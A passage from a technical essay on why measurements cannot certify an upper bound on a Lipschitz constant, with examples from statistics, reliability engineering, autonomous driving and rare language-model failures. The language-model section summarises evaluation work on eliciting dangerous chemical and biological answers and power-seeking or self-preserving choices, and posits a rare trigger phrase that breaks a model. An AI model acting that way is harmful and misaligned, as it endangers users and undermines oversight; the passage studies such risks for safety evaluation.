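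For example, suppose we apply a valid 95% procedure to 1,000 random measurements of the test function without the spike. If the spike were there, the measurements would miss it about 98% of the time, so the procedure must return at least 50,000 with a probability of at least 93%. A spike with a half-width of one billionth has a slope of 500 million, and a set of 1,000 measurements would hit it about twice in a million attempts. The procedure must therefore return at least 500 million about 95% of the time, even though the function's Lipschitz constant is 0.628.

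The theorem cannot be improved, because a procedure that ignores the data and returns infinity with probability 0.95 and zero otherwise is valid at the 95% level. If a procedure always returns a finite number, its "95%" bound holds less than 1% of the time for some functions. On the test function, there is some M that the bound reaches less than 0.5% of the time. Adding a bump that is steeper than M, and so narrow that any data point lands on it less than 0.5% of the time, produces such a function.

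The proof works for a bump of any height, so the theorem still holds when the hazard score must lie between 0 and 1. It holds even for a bump a millionth high, which would raise the constant without creating any danger. A smooth bump of the same height and width as the triangular one is at least as steep somewhere, so the theorem also holds for a procedure that is valid only for infinitely smooth functions.

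### Procedures that choose their own measurements

SafeOpt and AdaLIPO choose each input based on earlier readings, but this does not help them find the spike, because the spike does not change any reading taken outside it.

To prove this, divide the interval into m equal cells and run the procedure on f. It makes n measurements, so it visits at most n cells. The probabilities of visiting each cell therefore add up to at most n, and at least one cell is visited with probability at most n/m. Put the bump in that cell. The procedure makes the same choices on f₊ as on f until it first measures inside the cell, which happens with probability at most n/m. The rest of the proof is the same, with n/m in place of 2wn. With 1,000 measurements and a million cells, the bump has a slope of a million and the procedure finds it with probability at most 1/1,000.

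The same argument works in several dimensions, with small cubes as cells. It also covers procedures without a fixed number of measurements, provided they always stop, because there is some n for which nearly all runs stop within n measurements.

This proof can place the bump after inspecting the procedure because the guarantee covers every function, including the one with that bump. But inspecting the procedure is unnecessary, since the search misses a bump in a randomly chosen cell with probability at least 1 − n/m.

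Malherbe and Vayatis prove a similar result for the search for a maximum. For any algorithm, number of measurements, gap C and probability below 1, there is a Lipschitz function whose maximum exceeds the highest value found by at least C, with at least that probability. If the function is a hazard score, the worst hazard can therefore exceed the worst observed hazard by any amount. An engineer who estimates the worst hazard directly, without first estimating the Lipschitz constant, still faces the same problem.

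### Kernel norms

The proof needs almost no change for Matérn kernels. Their spaces contain bumps that vanish outside a small interval, with rounded corners for the smoother kernels. As a bump of fixed height narrows, the kernel distance between its peak and its edge tends to zero, so its norm must grow without bound by the inequality between function values and kernel distance. With the exponential kernel and ℓ = 0.1, narrowing the spike's half-width to one billionth raises its norm from about 50 to about 5,000. Any valid upper bound on the norm must therefore be infinite with probability at least 1 − α.

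The squared-exponential (Gaussian) kernel needs a different construction. The values of a function in its space on any interval determine the whole function, so the space contains no bump that vanishes outside a small region.

It does contain functions that vanish at the measured inputs. Take an untried input z, start with the kernel bump centred there, and subtract the interpolant that matches this bump at every tried input. Dividing by the variance σ²(z) gives a function g that equals 1 at z and 0 at every tried input. Its norm is 1/σ(z). For one measurement at 0.5, with ℓ = 0.1 and z = 0.7, this is

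g(x) = (k(x, 0.7) − 0.135 · k(x, 0.5)) / 0.982,

which has a norm of about 1.01. Adding 1,000 · g to the target function leaves the reading at 0.5 exactly as it was and adds 1,000 to the value at 0.7. The norm of the sum is at least 1,009 minus the norm of the original function. Larger multiples push the norm as high as one likes, and the data have exactly the same distribution for all of them. If the inputs are fixed in advance, the conclusion follows at once, with no small probability to subtract.

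A bound on the hazard score does not give a bound on its norm. The functions above grow in height, so a bounded score would rule out the tallest of them. But functions in the Gaussian space can also come within any distance ε > 0 of any continuous function on the interval, including the spike, and a small correction makes them exactly zero at the tried inputs.

Random inputs need one more step, because g depends on where the inputs fall. Take a function within ε of the spike and leave it uncorrected. Away from the spike it shifts each reading by at most ε. If the noise is normal with standard deviation s, such a shift changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.4ε/s per reading, which vanishes as ε shrinks. (Exact readings at random inputs leave a curious loophole. Two different functions in the Gaussian space agree at only finitely many points of the interval, so a procedure could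 return a finite bound whenever the readings match one particular function to infinitely many decimal places, and infinity otherwise. Any noise closes the loophole.)

The upper-bound method of Wenzel and colleagues is consistent with the theorem because it relies on assumptions about smoothness and grid spacing that finite data cannot confirm.

### Earlier results in statistics

In *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, Bahadur and Savage (1956) showed that inference about the mean of an unknown distribution faces a similar obstacle. Suppose a test wrongly rejects the hypothesis that the mean is zero at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then it also rejects at most 5% of the time when the mean is a million, so it is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time without using the data.

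Their proof uses a rare large value in place of the narrow bump in the proof above. Replacing one draw in 100,000 by the value 100 billion raises the mean by a million, yet a sample of 1,000 draws contains no replaced value 99% of the time. The t-test fails on a similar example. A variable that equals −0.99999 once in 100,000 draws and 0.00001 otherwise has a mean of exactly zero. In 99% of samples of 1,000 draws, every observation is 0.00001, so the estimated spread is zero and the test rejects the true hypothesis of a zero mean with apparent certainty. Useful confidence intervals for a mean become possible when the observations are known to lie between fixed limits, and those limits have to come from outside the sample.

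Data alone can bound the Lipschitz constant from below but not from above. They bound the mean in neither direction, because a rare value can raise or lower it. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, explained this asymmetry for features of an unknown probability density, such as its number of modes (peaks). A sample can show with 95% confidence that a density has at least three modes, because a small change to the density cannot remove three clear ones. It generally cannot show that the density has at most three, because a small change can add a mode so tiny that any sample could miss it.

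Adding a spike too narrow to notice can raise L without limit, but a small change to the function cannot lower L by much. If f has a slope of 0.59 between two points, every function close to f at those points has nearly the same slope between them. The same asymmetry holds for the kernel norm.

Donoho also showed how to compute the lower bound, by constructing a region around the data that contains the true distribution with probability 1 − α and taking the smallest value of the feature in that region. The noise-corrected slope estimate is the same method applied to functions, because it equals the smallest Lipschitz constant among all functions that pass within E of every reading. Keslin's bound also follows this method, since it is the smallest constant that he cannot reject.

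Upper bounds on the function itself have the same problem. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves*, citing Donoho, notes that confidence bands for arbitrary curves are usually trivial, so one has to restrict the curves, for example with a smoothness condition.

If an engineer assumes a generous limit, say L ≤ 50, the band stays wide even when the function turns out to be gentle, as Low (1997) showed in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*. Suppose the true function is the test function, whose constant is 0.628, and the data are the eleven evenly spaced readings. Halfway between two of them, at x = 0.65, functions with L ≤ 50 that give identical readings take values spread over a range of about 4.9. A valid 95% interval must contain each of those values with probability at least 0.95 under the same distribution of data. On average it therefore covers at least 95% of the range,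 so its expected length is at least 4.7, on a scale where the safety limit is 0.5.

Low's inequality also covers functions whose data are merely hard to tell apart. If the distributions of the data differ by at most ε, on a scale where 2 means that they never overlap, the expected length of the interval is at least

(1 − α − ε/4) · ω,

where ω is the furthest that the quantity of interest can move, from its true value, among the allowed functions within ε of the truth. Low applied this to estimating a density at a point. If the only assumption is a limit on the slope of the density, intervals that are valid for every allowed density shrink like n^(−1/3), so a thousand times more data make them ten times shorter. They shrink no faster when the true density is infinitely smooth, although an interval designed for very smooth densities would shrink almost 32 times. Low notes exceptions under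 some restrictions on shape, such as certain classes of monotone functions.

Data can still show that an assumed constant is too small. *Set Membership Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (Milanese and Novara, 2004) assumes limits on the noise and on the steepness of the unknown function, then keeps every function that satisfies both limits and fits the data. If no function remains, at least one of the assumptions is false. The paper applies this approach to a water heater and to a vehicle with controlled suspension.

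For slopes, this check compares the assumed constant with the lower estimate. Eleven exact readings of the test function rule out L = 0.5, because the steepest observed slope is 0.588. They do not rule out L = 0.6, although it is also too low whether or not the function includes the spike. A constant that passes the check is compatible with the data, as is every larger one, but it can still be far below the true value.

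### Estimators that converge

Several estimators converge to the true constant as data accumulate. This does not contradict the theorem, because the sample size beyond which a consistent estimator is accurate with high probability depends on the function, and no single size works for all functions. For example, 35,000 random points give an even chance of touching the spike, but if its half-width is one billionth, the same chance requires 350 million. Someone who has collected 35,000 points does not know which case applies.

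The convergence theorems are consistent with this. Malherbe and Vayatis's bound depends on Γ, the unknown probability that the slope between two random points is steep enough, and a sample that misses the spike would also give a wrong estimate of Γ.

Resampling does not solve the problem. A bootstrap draws new samples from the recorded data and measures how much the estimate varies between them, so if the recorded points all miss the spike, every resample misses it too. Low mentions that confidence intervals whose length adapts through resampling often have poor coverage. He adds that an estimator may adapt to the smoothness of the unknown function while it remains "impossible to make a data dependent claim on how well you have done".

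One way to get a rate is to limit the second derivatives. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) studies a learner who repeatedly picks a point and receives a noisy reward. The method divides the domain into bins, estimates the average reward in each, and computes the steepest change between nearby bins. Apart from noise, this estimate never exceeds L, and it falls short of L by at most an amount proportional to M times the bin width, where M is the assumed limit on the second derivatives. The learner does not need to know M, because an inaccurate estimate only reduces its reward. Turning the estimate into a certified upper bound on L does require M, which is another regularity constant. A narrow bump raises M even faster than it raises L, so the theorem also rules out a data-only upper bound on M.

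### Are spikes too unnatural to matter?

A common objection to the theorem is that real systems do not have spikes a hundred-thousandth wide. Malherbe and Vayatis say something similar about the functions behind one of their own worst-case results, which are almost constant except for a spike and "do not present a large interest from a practical perspective". That is reasonable for optimization, where missing a very narrow peak only means losing the chance to use it. In safety work, a missed hazard can cause an accident, although a narrow enough one may be so rare that it never matters.

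The objection that such spikes are unnatural may well be right for a particular steering controller or chemical reactor, but it is a claim about the system that does not come from the measurements. It also depends on how tall and narrow a spike must be to count as unnatural. For example, if no bump of height 0.5 has a half-width below 0.01, then bumps of that height have an average slope of at most 50. Anyone who states precisely which spikes are unnatural has therefore already supplied something close to a regularity constant.

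Even a very strong belief in smoothness does not give an upper bound on a function's norm unless it includes a numerical limit. Every function in the Gaussian kernel's space is infinitely smooth, which rules out triangular spikes, but the space contains functions of arbitrarily large norm that fit any given finite data set.

A Bayesian can express the belief as a probability instead. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hazard has a spike like the one in the example somewhere in the interval. After 1,000 random measurements that find no spike, her probability should fall from 0.00100 to 0.00098. She can sensibly conclude that the hazard probably has no such spike, but almost entirely because of what she believed before measuring anything.

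### What a sample of pairs can certify

A weaker statement about slopes does follow from data alone. Draw n independent pairs of inputs from some distribution, measure the function exactly, and let L̂ be the largest slope among the n pairs. Then, with confidence 1 − β, a fresh pair from the same distribution has a slope above L̂ with probability at most

ε = ln(1/β)/n.

If more than a fraction ε of all possible pairs have slopes above L̂, the largest sampled slope, then none of the n sampled pairs came from the steepest fraction ε. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−nε) = β. For 3,000 pairs and 95% confidence, ε is 3.0/3,000, or 0.001. The argument holds however irregular the function is, even if it is discontinuous.

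The bound requires independent pairs, so 3,000 pairs take 6,000 separate inputs. Seventy-eight inputs also form about 3,000 pairs, but the bound does not apply because those pairs share points. With noisy readings, the bound applies to the slopes between the readings, not to the slopes of the function.

The spike shows how little this certificate implies about L. About 89% of samples of 3,000 uniformly random pairs miss the spike and give an L̂ of about 0.63. The certificate then bounds the fraction of fresh pairs steeper than L̂ at 0.1%. That bound holds even with the spike, because only 0.004% of random pairs include a point on it, but the true Lipschitz constant is some 80,000 times larger than L̂. The theorem rules out a bound on the supremum over all pairs, whereas the certificate allows a small fraction of pairs to be steeper.

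The certificate covers only the distribution of random pairs that produced the sample, and a method that searches for the best setting or expands its safe set departs from that distribution. Suppose an optimizer compares each candidate setting with the known safe point at 0.5 and settles on 0.7 because performance is best there. With the spike, the slope between those two points is 0.405/0.2, or about 2. This slope exceeds L̂ every time the system uses that setting, rather than once in a thousand times.

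The number of uses also matters. Even if a system draws fresh pairs from exactly the right distribution, it could encounter one slope above L̂ per day on average if it uses a thousand pairs a day. Some of these slopes would be harmless, because a slope above L̂ causes an accident only if the hazard is also near its limit.

The closeness guarantee that Jin and colleagues claim for their noise-corrected slope estimate should be read as this same certificate. They cite a learning-theory theorem about lines that separate points. Given at least (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) sampled points, a line with every sampled point on one side has an error below ε, with probability above 1 − δ. They treat the estimated constant as the slope of such a line, where each point records the difference between two outputs and the distance between the two inputs. The sample-size formula is the one above with δ in place of β,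 and "error" means the probability that a fresh pair is steeper than the estimate.

The theorem also requires independent draws, but their data are successive states along recorded trajectories, and their estimate takes the maximum over all pairs of states. The sample size in the formula should be the number of independent pairs, which is far smaller than the total number of pairs.

They use the estimated constant to build an envelope around the recorded system's behaviour and reject any new trajectory that cannot fit inside. In their example, they check whether a swarm of vehicles is gathering around its centre or dispersing. If the constant is too low, the envelope can be too narrow, and the check can reject a trajectory that the original system produced. Their largest simulated check compares about 15 steps with 208 recorded data points, which makes some 3,100 pairs. Even if each pair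 had only a 0.001 chance of being steeper than the estimate, about three such pairs could be expected in that check.

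## Rare hazards and data gathered only where it is safe

An instrument can read the hazard score in the running example. For the most serious hazards, the target function is instead a small probability p(x), the chance that one run at setting x ends in catastrophe. No instrument can read p(x), because a run shows only whether the catastrophe happened. Plaut and colleagues allow that an observer may sometimes detect "close calls", but consider it unrealistic to observe the precise probability. Close calls help estimate p(x) only if someone knows how often they turn into catastrophes, and that probability also has to be estimated.

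The theorem that rules out upper bounds from data alone still holds here. Two ordinary measurements were enough to give a lower estimate, but when the target function is the risk of catastrophe, even a lower estimate requires observing catastrophes.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose n independent runs at one setting all end without a catastrophe. If the risk per run is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

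(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The second step holds approximately because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For example, after 3,000 clean runs we can say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. The bound on the share of steep pairs, ln(1/β)/n, came from the same argument.

When no hazardous event has been recorded, the observed rate is 0 at every setting, so the steepest observed slope is also 0. This gives no information about how steeply the true rate changes between settings.

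Suppose an engineer has a valid Lipschitz constant and uses the LoSBO rule to move from known settings to new ones. Her limit is a risk of 1 in 1,000 per run, and L = 0.01, so the risk changes by at most 1 in 1,000 over a tenth of the range. After 3,000 clean runs at one setting, the upper bound on the risk equals her limit, which leaves no margin to move. After 6,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.0005 and the margin is 0.0005, which lets her move by 0.05. Crossing the whole range takes 20 such steps, or 120,000 runs, and no other number of runs per step gives a lower total. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000 everywhere, those runs would still cause about 12 catastrophes. Each step also has a 5% chance that its bound is wrong.

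### The cost of a slope

To estimate a slope, the engineer has to compare the risk at two settings. Let them be a distance δ apart, with a risk of about p at each, and make n runs at both. The observed rate at one setting has variance p(1 − p)/n, or about p/n when p is small. The difference between two observed rates has twice that variance, and dividing by δ turns the difference into a slope. The standard error of the slope is therefore

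ε = √(2p/n) / δ, which gives n = 2p/(εδ)².

For p = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 2,000 runs at each setting and about four expected catastrophes in total.

Four catastrophes are too few to reliably distinguish a doubling of the risk from no change. A slope of 0.01 over a distance of 0.1 would double the risk from 0.001 to 0.002, but the standard error is as large as that slope. Cutting the standard error to a third of the slope takes nine times as many runs, 18,000 at each setting, and about 36 catastrophes. Detecting a doubling with the same precision takes 18/p runs at each setting, so a hazard ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs, and the expected number of catastrophes stays at 36.

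Halving the distance δ between the two settings quadruples the number of runs needed. To estimate the same slope with the same standard error over a distance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the engineer needs 200,000 runs at each setting and should expect about 400 catastrophes. Changes over short distances therefore take the most runs to measure, unless they are so large that a few runs reveal them. If a narrow spike raises the risk to one half, a handful of runs on the spike will show it, because about half of them will end in catastrophe.

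### Where the data come from

The formulas above assume that the runs are a fair sample of the conditions that matter, but safety data seldom are. Operators avoid settings that worry them, safe-exploration methods try only inputs that their bounds classify as safe, and a run that ends in disaster may destroy its record. Each of these reduces the data from regions where risk rises.

Suppose the risk of an accident per run is 1 in 100,000 at every setting up to 0.8, then rises linearly to 1 in 10 at setting 1, so the Lipschitz constant is about 0.5. Experienced operators know that high settings are risky and go above 0.8 in only one run out of 1,000. In 10,000 runs, about ten fall in the steep region, where the average risk is 0.05. There is about a 55% chance that none of the 10,000 runs has an accident, in which case the rule of three bounds the risk at 3 in 10,000 per run. That bound is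 correct for these operators, whose true average risk is 0.6 in 10,000. But an optimizer that finds the best performance at 0.95 and stays there faces a risk of 0.075 per run, 250 times the bound.

A method that expands its safe set in small steps has the same trouble with this function. All its early data come from below 0.8, where the risk is flat. If its user re-estimates L from those data, the estimate stays near zero, and the method takes its longest steps just before the risk starts to rise.

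Lost records do more damage, because they can invalidate the rule of three itself. Suppose 1,000 robots each attempt 100 runs with a true risk of 1 in 100 per run, and a robot that has a catastrophe sends back no log. About 366 robots finish, and their logs contain 36,600 runs without a catastrophe. Applying the rule to those logs gives an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 12,000, which is about 120 times too low. The rule assumes that a record of n runs is clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the risk per run, but if only clean records reach the analyst, that probability is 1 whatever p is.

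Data can also mislead about settings that operators use often. If drivers choose a high speed only on dry roads, the data contain no measurements of the risk a controller takes when it picks the same speed in the rain. Recording the road surface as another input exposes that gap, but someone must first think to record it.

### Ultra-reliable software

Reliability engineers faced this arithmetic decades ago. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even a critical system that just meets this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

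By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives a similar answer. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t₀ hours without failure, should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. The system therefore has an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours, so a median time to failure of a billion hours takes a billion hours of testing without failure. Someone who wants to claim a median of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must already believe in a figure close to a million before the test. The test then adds almost nothing, and the claim depends on the reasons for that prior belief.

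Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With one test unit, the expected time to observe a single failure is 10 billion hours, or over a million years. With 10,000 units it is 114 years, and they say that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten units.

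They also examined two ways to shorten the wait. The first is to fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini report that returns diminish because frequent faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers cannot simply count failure-free hours from before the repair as evidence for the repaired program.

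The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and a vote overrules any version that disagrees with the other two. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testing can measure the first rate but not the second, so the claim depends on independence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence would predict about one joint failure in 10 billion hours, but the true rate is one in 10 million hours, and a 100-year test would probably show none. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

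Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute such a model but never confirm it for ultra-reliable software. The same is true of an assumed Lipschitz constant tested against data.

If a mechanical part survives an overload, engineers can infer that it will survive normal loads, because damage increases steadily with load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software validators cannot assume this kind of continuity, because particular, non-obvious combinations of events trigger software failures. For software, there may be no useful measure of distance between situations for which L is both finite and small.

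According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its most demanding safety level. Another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by such tests.

### Driving to safety

Driving is a more favourable case, because crashes are common enough to count and the human record provides a benchmark. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that they match or beat that rate, and did the same for injuries and crashes.

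| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

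The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the failure rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles. The human benchmark also changes over time. In 1994, the death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

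When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, none fatal. With no deaths in that distance, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the death rate of about 230 per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. Even 100 million miles without a death would show only that the rate is below 3 per 100 million, a bound nearly three times the human rate. A mileage total is therefore much stronger evidence about crashes and injuries than about deaths.

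The test miles were also a selected sample, because trained operators almost always sat behind the wheel, ready to take over if a failure seemed imminent. Developers can analyse each intervention afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed without it, but they must rely on a model of the car and the traffic, since the outcome without the intervention was never observed.

Every figure in the table is for one average rate. A designer who wants a regularity constant needs to know how the rate changes between conditions, for example from dry roads to heavy rain. By the formula for the data needed to estimate a slope, detecting a doubling of the death rate would take about 1.7 billion miles in each condition and about 36 deaths.

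### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Rare failures are a serious problem for language models because so many people use them. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events too unlikely to appear in testing will occur with non-negligible frequency once the public uses a model. But unlike with cars and aircraft, a developer can measure the probability of a failure directly. She can put the same query to the model thousands of times, or read the probability of a given answer from the model's output, and a harmful answer in the laboratory injures nobody.

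Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used this advantage in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast failures that had not yet happened. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a specified bad behaviour. They then used only a small evaluation set to estimate the highest elicitation probability among the many queries that users would send.

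Suppose the worst 1 in 100 evaluation queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻³. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 3/4, and the method extrapolates by assuming that each further tenfold increase does the same. The exponent is then −2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which is a probability of about 2%. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the second measurement had been half as large (0.0005), the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 0.6%.

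Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The forecast depends on the assumption that the largest scores follow the Gumbel family, for which extreme-value theory predicts a straight line. They chose Gumbel over the other two extreme-value families partly by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of the error falls steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training.

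The tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, an extrapolation by a factor of up to 900. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

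For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The extrapolation was too low in 34% of cases, an improvement on the simpler method's 72%, but an upper bound certified at 95% confidence could be too low in at most 5%.

Jones and colleagues also tried a setting without attackers. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medicine. They then forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation set had made the bad answer the more likely one.

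A rare trigger would defeat the method just as the spike defeats slope estimates. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that reliably breaks the model. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries misses the phrase 99% of the time. When it does, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast extends their trend. A deployment with 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of containing the phrase. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They tested only up to a factor of 1,000, while a widely used model receives billions of queries a day.

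The forecast also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing evaluation queries from past usage or a small beta test, but note that real attackers may adapt to the model, which would break the assumption. The same selection effect appears here, because people who try out a new model have not yet learned its weaknesses.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query in an evaluation set and uses these estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen queries. The predictions were reliable on 7,725 harmful requests (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each), but the test was fairly easy. The evaluation set held 30% of the requests, so the method only had to extrapolate to a set about 2.3 times larger. If individual paraphrases were split at random, as the description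 suggests, the evaluation set also contained a paraphrase of almost every unseen request.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a loss function for scoring estimates of rare-event probabilities. It lets the user penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, while the true probability still gets the best expected score. The loss can rank forecasting methods by the error that matters for safety, but computing it requires a reference value for the true probability, which nobody has for physical catastrophes.

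*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies extreme-value forecasting beyond language models and changes the agent as well as the forecast. During training, it randomly splits each set of tasks into a small part for fitting the forecast and a large part that stands in for deployment, so that the agent learns behaviour whose worst case can be predicted from the small part. It also compares forecasting with importance sampling and multilevel splitting, which steer tests towards failure and then correct the estimated probability to account for this. Both can be accurate, but they rely on causing many failures during the evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

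## What knowledge from outside the data can justify a constant

An upper bound on a regularity constant has to rest on information that the measurements do not contain. This information may come from physics, how engineers built the system, experience with similar machines, or a belief about the function's general shape. In every case, the bound then depends on another claim, which may be easier to check than the constant itself.

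### Physical law

A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a stops after a distance of v²/(2a). The slope of that distance with respect to speed is v/a. If the speed never exceeds 15 metres per second and the brakes always achieve at least 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance changes by at most 15/5 = 3 metres for each metre per second of change in speed. An engineer who has measured a 10-metre stop from 10 metres per second can conclude that the car will stop within 16 metres from 12 metres per second, where the formula gives 14.4 metres.

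The law of motion is well established, but the braking figure is an assumption that fails on ice. If an icy road allows only 1 metre per second squared, the steepest slope is 15 instead of 3, and a stop from the top speed takes 112.5 metres instead of 22.5. Treating the deceleration a as a second input does not remove the problem. At the top speed, the stopping distance changes by 4.5 metres per unit of deceleration when a is 5 and by 112.5 metres when a is 1, and this rate grows without limit as a approaches zero. Even with the original braking figure, a reaction time of half a second raises the constant from 3 to 3.5.

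Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, remark that control engineers often have prior bounds on the Lipschitz constant, for example from simplified first-order physical models. But the simplification can leave out the steep part. For example, a shaft turned by a motor vibrates most strongly at its resonant speed, but a first-order model has no resonance. If speed is measured as a fraction of the resonant speed and vibration as a multiple of its low-speed value, the model predicts a vibration that falls smoothly with speed, with a slope no steeper than 0.385. A real shaft with a damping ratio of 1% vibrates 50 times as strongly at resonance as at low speed, and its steepest slope is about 1,900. Like the spike, the strong vibration is confined to a narrow band, about 2% of the resonant speed wide.

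A second-order model includes the resonance and gives a steepest slope of about 0.19/ζ², where ζ is the damping ratio. To use this slope as a Lipschitz constant, the engineer needs a lower bound on ζ. If the true damping is half the assumed value, the constant is a quarter of the true value.

### Limits that designers build in

Engineers can also enforce a limit. A rate limiter stops an actuator's command from changing by more than a fixed amount per second, whatever the controller's output, so the command has a known Lipschitz constant in time. A 2-kilowatt heater can warm 10 kilograms of water by at most 0.048 °C per second, a limit that follows from the heater's power rating and the water's heat capacity. Water at 60 °C therefore cannot pass 60.5 °C within ten seconds. The limit would fail if the vessel held chemicals that release heat.

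An interlock shuts a machine down when a reading crosses a threshold, so it limits the value of a hazard instead of its slope. Where that limit works, nobody needs a regularity constant for the hazard. But if the target function is performance, as in LoSBO, and performance drops discontinuously at the setting where the interlock trips, the target function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Interlocks also fail sometimes. By the rule of three, showing that an interlock fails at most once in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 demands without a failure. But technicians can trigger an interlock on a bench, where a failure harms nobody, so this evidence is much easier to collect than evidence about the accident itself.

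A designer can limit the Lipschitz constant of a neural network in a similar way, by dividing each layer's matrix by its largest stretching factor whenever that factor exceeds 1. The product of the factors, which bounds the network's constant, is then at most 1, but the hazard also depends on how the world responds. Suppose that a fixed action lets the hazard change by at most A per unit of change in the situation, and that a fixed situation lets it change by at most B per unit of change in the action. If the network's constant is C, the hazard's constant is at most

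A + B · C.

With A = 0.5, B = 0.3 and C = 2, the bound is 1.1. Reducing C to 1 lowers the bound to 0.8, and no network can bring it below 0.5. The designer controls C, but A and B have to come from knowledge of the physical system.

### A limit on how suddenly the slope can change

Some assumptions let the data bound L without bounding it themselves. One example is the assumption that the largest second derivative of f is at most κ times its largest first derivative, L, for a given number κ. Suppose we measure f without noise at points a distance s apart, and let D be the steepest slope between neighbouring points.

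Suppose that f is steepest at x*, where its slope has size L. At a distance t from x*, the slope has changed by at most κL · t. The point x* lies in some gap between neighbouring measurements. By the mean value theorem, the line across that gap has the same slope as f at some point within the gap, and that point is at most s away from x*. The line's slope therefore has size at least L − κLs, and D cannot be smaller. So D ≥ L(1 − κs), and if κs is below 1,

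L ≤ D/(1 − κs).

The test function has a largest slope of 0.2π and a largest second derivative of 0.4π², so their ratio κ is 2π. With 101 evenly spaced points, D is 0.6279 and κs is 0.063, which gives L ≤ 0.670, compared with the true constant of 0.628.

Averaging over the gap halves the correction. The slope of the line is the average slope of f over the gap, and the average distance from x* to a point in the gap is at most s/2, so the bound becomes D/(1 − κs/2). This is 0.648 for the 101 points and 0.857 for 11 points.

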